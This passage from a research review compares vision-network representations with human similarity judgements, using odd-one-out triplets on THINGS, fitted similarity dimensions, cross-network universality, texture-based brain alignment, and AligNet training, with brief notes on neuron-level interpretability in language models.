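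The same distinction limits what we can learn about image representations from the language-model studies. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons contribute to the output of models such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron's inputs look unrelated, but it promotes the word "John" both in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in text about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that each of these neurons adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the running total. The neurons are therefore closer to directions in a representation than to its coordinates.

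Other work on language models gives partial support. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) found that neurons describe a model's computation about as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. In an essay presented as a working hypothesis, Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, about 90% of "neuron poles", which count a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, have one main function. The exact figure, Cammarata says, depends on what counts as one function.

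In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the essay's companion paper, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested descriptions of neurons in a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Using only a neuron's description, a judge model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. That is a fairly easy comparison. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons mix unrelated concepts. They found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%.

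inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open language models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed for each token rose about twentyfold. Even if every neuron is easy to describe, explaining a single prediction may involve more of them as models grow.

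Some critics doubt the essay changes much. In the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University calls the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. That figure isn't directly comparable with Cammarata's 90%, because researchers can know what a neuron responds to without knowing how thousands of neurons combine to produce an answer.

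## Comparing networks with human judgements of similarity

A network can have many readable features and still place photographs at distances that don't match how similar people find them. The direct way to test for this match on ordinary photographs is to ask people which pictures belong together and check whether the network's representations group them the same way.

### The odd one out of three

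In the most common test, a person sees photographs of three objects and picks the one that fits least well with the others. A classifier does not output such a choice, so researchers calculate one from its representations. They compute the cosine similarity of each pair, take the most similar pair, and count the remaining photograph as the odd one out.

Suppose that a representation has only two numbers. The first is 1 if the picture shows an animal, and the second measures how green it is. A lizard is $(1, 2)$, a dog $(1, 0)$ and a leaf $(0, 2)$, which gives

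$$\cos(\text{lizard}, \text{leaf}) = 0.89, \quad \cos(\text{lizard}, \text{dog}) = 0.45, \quad \cos(\text{dog}, \text{leaf}) = 0.$$

The lizard and the leaf are the closest pair, so the network's odd one out is the dog. Most people would presumably pick the leaf, so the triplet would count as a disagreement. The network's odd-one-out accuracy is the share of triplets on which it matches the human answer, and random guessing would give an accuracy of one third.

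The pictures usually come from THINGS, a collection of photographs of 1,854 kinds of everyday object. According to *An Analysis of Human Alignment of Latent Diffusion Models* (2024), 12,340 people gave 4.7 million answers about them. There is no correct answer, and people often disagree. For example, any of the three choices is defensible for a knife, a table and a candelabra. If 15 out of 25 people choose the same object, the best possible prediction matches only 60% of the answers. The researchers who collected the judgements measured this ceiling by getting 25 answers for each of 1,000 triplets, and *Human alignment of neural network representations* reports that it is about 67%.

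### From millions of choices to a few dozen dimensions

Accuracy measures how often a network agrees with people but doesn't explain why. The 1,854 objects also form about 1.06 billion triplets, so 4.7 million answers cover less than half a percent of them. Researchers therefore fit a simple model to the answers. Each object $i$ gets a list of numbers $w_i$, one per dimension, and the model gives the probability that people group $i$ with $j$ and leave out $k$ as

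$$p = \frac{e^{w_i^\top w_j}}{e^{w_i^\top w_j} + e^{w_i^\top w_k} + e^{w_j^\top w_k}}.$$

Fitting adjusts the numbers to make the observed answers as probable as possible. If the lizard and the dog both have a high value on a dimension and the leaf doesn't, the model tends to group the two animals. Someone can then look at the objects with the highest values on that dimension and name what they share.

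The answers alone can't determine the dimensions, because rotating every $w_i$ in the same way leaves all the products unchanged. The method therefore requires that no number in $w_i$ is negative and that most are close to zero. Each object then has a few properties that can't cancel each other, which makes the dimensions easier to name.

*Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) did this for people and for VGG-16, an older convolutional classifier. The researchers calculated 20 million odd-one-out choices from VGG-16's penultimate-layer activations for 24,102 photographs of the same 1,854 kinds of object, using dot products instead of cosines. They reduced the human answers to 68 dimensions and the network's to 70. The human dimensions accounted for 91% of the variance in similarity that any model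 could explain, so they preserved most of the structure in people's answers.

### Same choices, different reasons

Two raters then judged whether each dimension was semantic (such as "food-related"), visual (such as "round" or "green") or a mixture, without knowing whether it came from people or a network. Semantic dimensions clearly dominated in people, while VGG-16 and four other networks had larger shares of visual and mixed dimensions. The raters agreed on 82% of their labels, and only 5 of the human dimensions and 6 of VGG-16's were unclear. A separate check with a text model instead of raters gave a similar result. Even CLIP, which had learned from captions, leaned towards visual dimensions, though less than the other networks.

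The network's similarities had a correlation of 0.55 with the human ones. The best-matched pair of dimensions reached 0.80, and it took 40 of the network's dimensions to account for 95% of the overall match, so the agreement doesn't depend on a few shared features. But dimensions that look alike can still differ. Mahner and colleagues found a dimension that seemed to stand for animals in both the network and the human judgements, but in the network's version, some animals had very low values, while cages and mesh had high ones.

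They also removed one dimension at a time from the fitted models and recorded which removal most changed each choice. People and the network often made the same choice for different reasons. For example, either could group a tomato with a strawberry and leave out a chair because the first two are food, or because they are red and round. Odd-one-out accuracy measures only whether the choices match, so it can overstate how similarly a network and a person organise objects.

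The set-up may explain some of the contrast. People judged one photograph of each object while the network processed 13, and the extra variety in appearance may have made visual dimensions easier to find. People may also compare objects by meaning but recognise them largely by appearance, which Mahner and colleagues do not rule out. Finally, the researchers calculated the network's odd-one-out choices, so these results concern distances between its representations and don't show what VGG-16 uses to classify a picture.

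How well networks match human judgements also depends on the pictures. *Using drawings and deep neural networks to characterize the building blocks* (Mukherjee and Rogers, 2025) compared five networks with human judgements of line drawings. When the drawings showed recognisable objects, people judged similarity mainly by category, and the networks' features explained little beyond category. For abstract drawings, the same features explained a significant part of the judgements. Networks therefore seem to capture some of the visual resemblance that people rely on when they can't recognise an object.

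### What 162 networks share

Perhaps the visual dimensions are peculiar to individual networks, while all networks tend to learn the semantic ones. Mahner and colleagues tested this in the study of 162 penultimate layers described earlier. For each pair of networks, they matched the 50 dimensions of one with the 50 of the other as closely as possible. A dimension's universality is its average agreement with its matches in the other 161 networks, corrected so that chance agreement scores 0.

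The 8,100 scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeated runs on the same network agreed at only about 0.84, so the most universal dimensions reached 64% of a realistic maximum. People could usually name a common theme in these dimensions, but rarely in those specific to one network. THINGS has several photographs of each kind of object, so one can measure how much a dimension varies between kinds and how much it varies among pictures of the same kind. About 78% of the variation was between kinds for the most universal tenth of the dimensions, while about 71% was within kinds for the least universal tenth, as happens when a dimension follows colour or viewpoint.

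A network's average universality had almost no correlation with its ImageNet accuracy (-0.04) or its size (0.08), and architecture had no significant effect. But in one controlled comparison of ResNet-50 networks trained on the same images, those trained to classify objects or scenes had more universal dimensions than those trained on tasks such as removing noise, though universality was low in all of them.

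Networks with more universal dimensions agreed better with people's odd-one-out choices (r = 0.76). They also better predicted recordings from two macaques' inferior temporal cortex, a late visual area involved in recognising objects (r = 0.74). Mahner and colleagues then split each network's dimensions into a more universal half and a more specific half. The universal half matched 42% of human choices and the specific half matched 37%, compared with 33% expected from guessing.

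The specific dimensions predict human choices only slightly better than guessing, yet they contribute about as much to each network's similarities as the universal dimensions do. This counts against the distance claim, because much of what makes two photographs close or distant in a given network has little to do with what people find similar. Giving a network's existing dimensions different weights could make its distances more human-like.

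In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) also found shared dimensions when they compared more than 200,000 dimensions from networks of many designs and from every depth. Some of the shared dimensions captured simple image statistics, and others captured higher-level meaning. Structure that networks share also matches human brain responses better than structure specific to one network, but it isn't obvious that this is because networks and brains both represent objects.

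### Textures in networks and brains

*Shared texture-like representations, not global form, underlie deep neural network alignment* (August 2026) argues that networks can predict brain responses well because brains and networks both respond to texture. Part of the motivation is that making networks better at recognising objects doesn't reliably make them better at predicting neural responses, which is odd if the match comes from shared object recognition.

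An experiment by Loke, Soerensen and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Networks Are Predictive of Neural Data Through Textures*, shows how one can test the idea. They recorded electrical activity from the scalp (EEG) while 57 people looked at 200 THINGS photographs in three versions:

- the original photograph
- a synthetic texture with the same local patterns but no recognisable object
- the object cut out from its background

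Each picture appeared for 100 milliseconds, and each person saw every version 20 times. For every pair of pictures, Loke and colleagues measured how much the EEG patterns differed and how much a network's activations differed. They fitted a regression from one set of differences to the other and tested it on 15 other people and 100 other pictures. They did this for five architectures, including ResNet-50 and a vision transformer.

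All five networks predicted the EEG best when people were looking at the textures. When people looked at the original photographs, the networks' activations for those photographs predicted the EEG only slightly better than their activations for the textures did. Most of the match with the EEG therefore remained after everything a person could name had been removed from the images.

But this doesn't show that networks or brains represent only texture. Loke and colleagues made the textures with VGG-19, so the textures preserve what a convolutional network responds to. This may favour the networks. EEG may also be a poor measure of object recognition. *Scene segmentation processes drive EEG-DCNN alignment* reports that early layers predict EEG better than the later layers that specialise in objects, and concludes that EEG mainly reflects how the brain separates a scene into parts.

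Recordings from inside the brain give the texture account some support. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, used the responses of individual neurons to guide two image generators towards pictures that activated those neurons strongly. One generator was better at textures and the other at whole objects. Neurons in two earlier visual areas responded more strongly to the texture generator's pictures. In the posterior inferotemporal cortex, a later area, many responded equally well to pictures from both, which suggests that they respond to local patterns found in both kinds of picture.

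Brain activity can also depend on the kind of object a picture shows. *Feature-based principles of category selectivity in human visual cortex* examined brain scans of three people looking at pictures of hundreds of kinds of object from THINGS. Their inferior temporal cortex responded selectively to faces, bodies and scenes, as expected, and the analysis also found previously unknown selectivities. This doesn't rule out the texture account, because pictures of the same kind of object often share local patterns too.

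Even a good match between network and brain activity may involve activity that has nothing to do with recognition. Sexton and Love (2022) therefore propose a stricter test, which replaces a layer's activity with brain activity and checks whether the network still recognises the object. This tests whether the network uses what it shares with the brain to make its decision.

### Teaching a network which pictures belong together

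If a network's distances are wrong mainly because it gives its features the wrong weights, human judgements might be enough to correct them. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, which appeared in *Nature* in 2025, developed a method called AligNet for this:

1. Take a large pretrained network and fit an affine map (a matrix and a constant vector) that makes its representations predict the human choices on THINGS. The result is the teacher.
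2. Group ImageNet photographs by their representations in the teacher, and use the groups to draw triplets in which two pictures tend to be more closely related than the third.
3. Label each triplet with the teacher's probabilities for the three possible answers.
4. Train other networks until their similarities give about the same probabilities.

The teacher matched 61.7% of human choices on THINGS, close to the ceiling of 66.7%. This is informative because an affine map can't add information about the picture. In the lizard example, multiplying the first number by 4 turns the representations into $(4, 2)$, $(4, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$. The similarity of the lizard and the dog rises to 0.89, that of the lizard and the leaf falls to 0.45, and the leaf becomes the odd one out. A linear probe could have told animals from plants perfectly before the change, so the representations already contained the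 distinction, but the distances between them didn't reflect it.

Before training, a label-trained vision transformer placed lizards near some plants and fruits that shared their colour, texture or background, but after training it placed them near other animals.

To test the networks on new judgements, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected a set of human choices called Levels. Some triplets contain three broadly different things, some contain three things from one category, and some test whether the network separates one category from another. The table gives the range across networks, as agreement with the majority of people:

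| Triplets | Before | After | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different things | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Same category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Category boundary | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

Training improved the networks most on broad comparisons, where they had been weakest. It helped little where a network was already good. DINOv1 stayed at about 63% on triplets from one category, and a large transformer trained on labels stayed at about 93% on category boundaries. The networks can score above the rate at which people agree with one another because their target is the majority's answer, from which individuals often differ.

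The networks' uncertainty also became more human-like. People take longer to judge hard triplets, and for the broad comparisons the correlation between a network's uncertainty and people's response times rose from below 0.2 to about 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 language model that accepts images, did about as well on Levels as the better networks had before training.

Better distances were useful for other tasks. When a classifier had only one labelled example of each class, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset. Accuracy also improved when the test pictures came from different subgroups of a class than the training pictures. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that networks tend to misclassify, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025) reports that encoders adjusted towards human judgements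 made it easier to identify from brain signals which picture a person was looking at, with gains of up to 21%.

This training seems to strengthen what networks already share. Mahner and colleagues found that it raised universality in eight of nine networks, along with their match to macaque recordings and human choices. In Colin and colleagues' study of six transformers, networks that agreed more with people about broad categories also had features that people understood better, but agreement about fine visual detail showed no such relationship.

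All of the human guidance in AligNet comes from THINGS, and the teacher labels the ImageNet triplets. Networks trained on these labels may therefore learn the teacher's mistakes as well as its improvements. The gains on Levels are still good evidence that much of the structure they learn reflects human judgements, because the Levels judgements came from people and were not used in training.

### Why photographs and optimised images give different answers

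Networks and people pick the same odd one out in many triplets of photographs, yet people can't recognise late-layer metamers from the same kinds of network. The worked example with the faint pattern shows how both can be true. With $R(x) = x_1 + 20\,x_3$, two photographs of dogs both have the representation 1 and a photograph of an empty room has 0, so the room is the odd one out for both the network and people. Adding 0.05 of the faint pattern to the room raises its representation to 1. The network then has no odd one out, but people still pick the room.

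The THINGS judgements can't reveal this, because they cover a sample of combinations of photographs that each show one nameable object, and the accuracy is an average over that sample. A search for matched pairs or metamers can reach any possible image, but it doesn't estimate how common the exceptions it finds are. CLIP-blind pairs are ordinary photographs, like those in THINGS, but they were selected by a search.

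A network can also fail in the opposite way. If $R(x)$ recorded only a picture's average colour, making it match another picture's would usually require tinting the picture visibly, so invisible changes would have little effect. But $R(x)$ would also group a lizard with a leaf of the same colour. Good results on one kind of test are therefore only weak evidence that a network would do well on the other.

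AligNet's gains on ImageNet-A also don't show that its training makes networks resist the matching search, because ImageNet-A consists of natural photographs. In the lizard example, giving more weight to the animal would not reduce the weight on a faint pattern.

Optimised images can reveal differences between networks that photographs miss. In the Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (October 2026), leading models appeared to predict brain activity equally well. Differences emerged when researchers used the models to synthesise images meant to control how strongly particular neurons fired and showed those images to monkeys.
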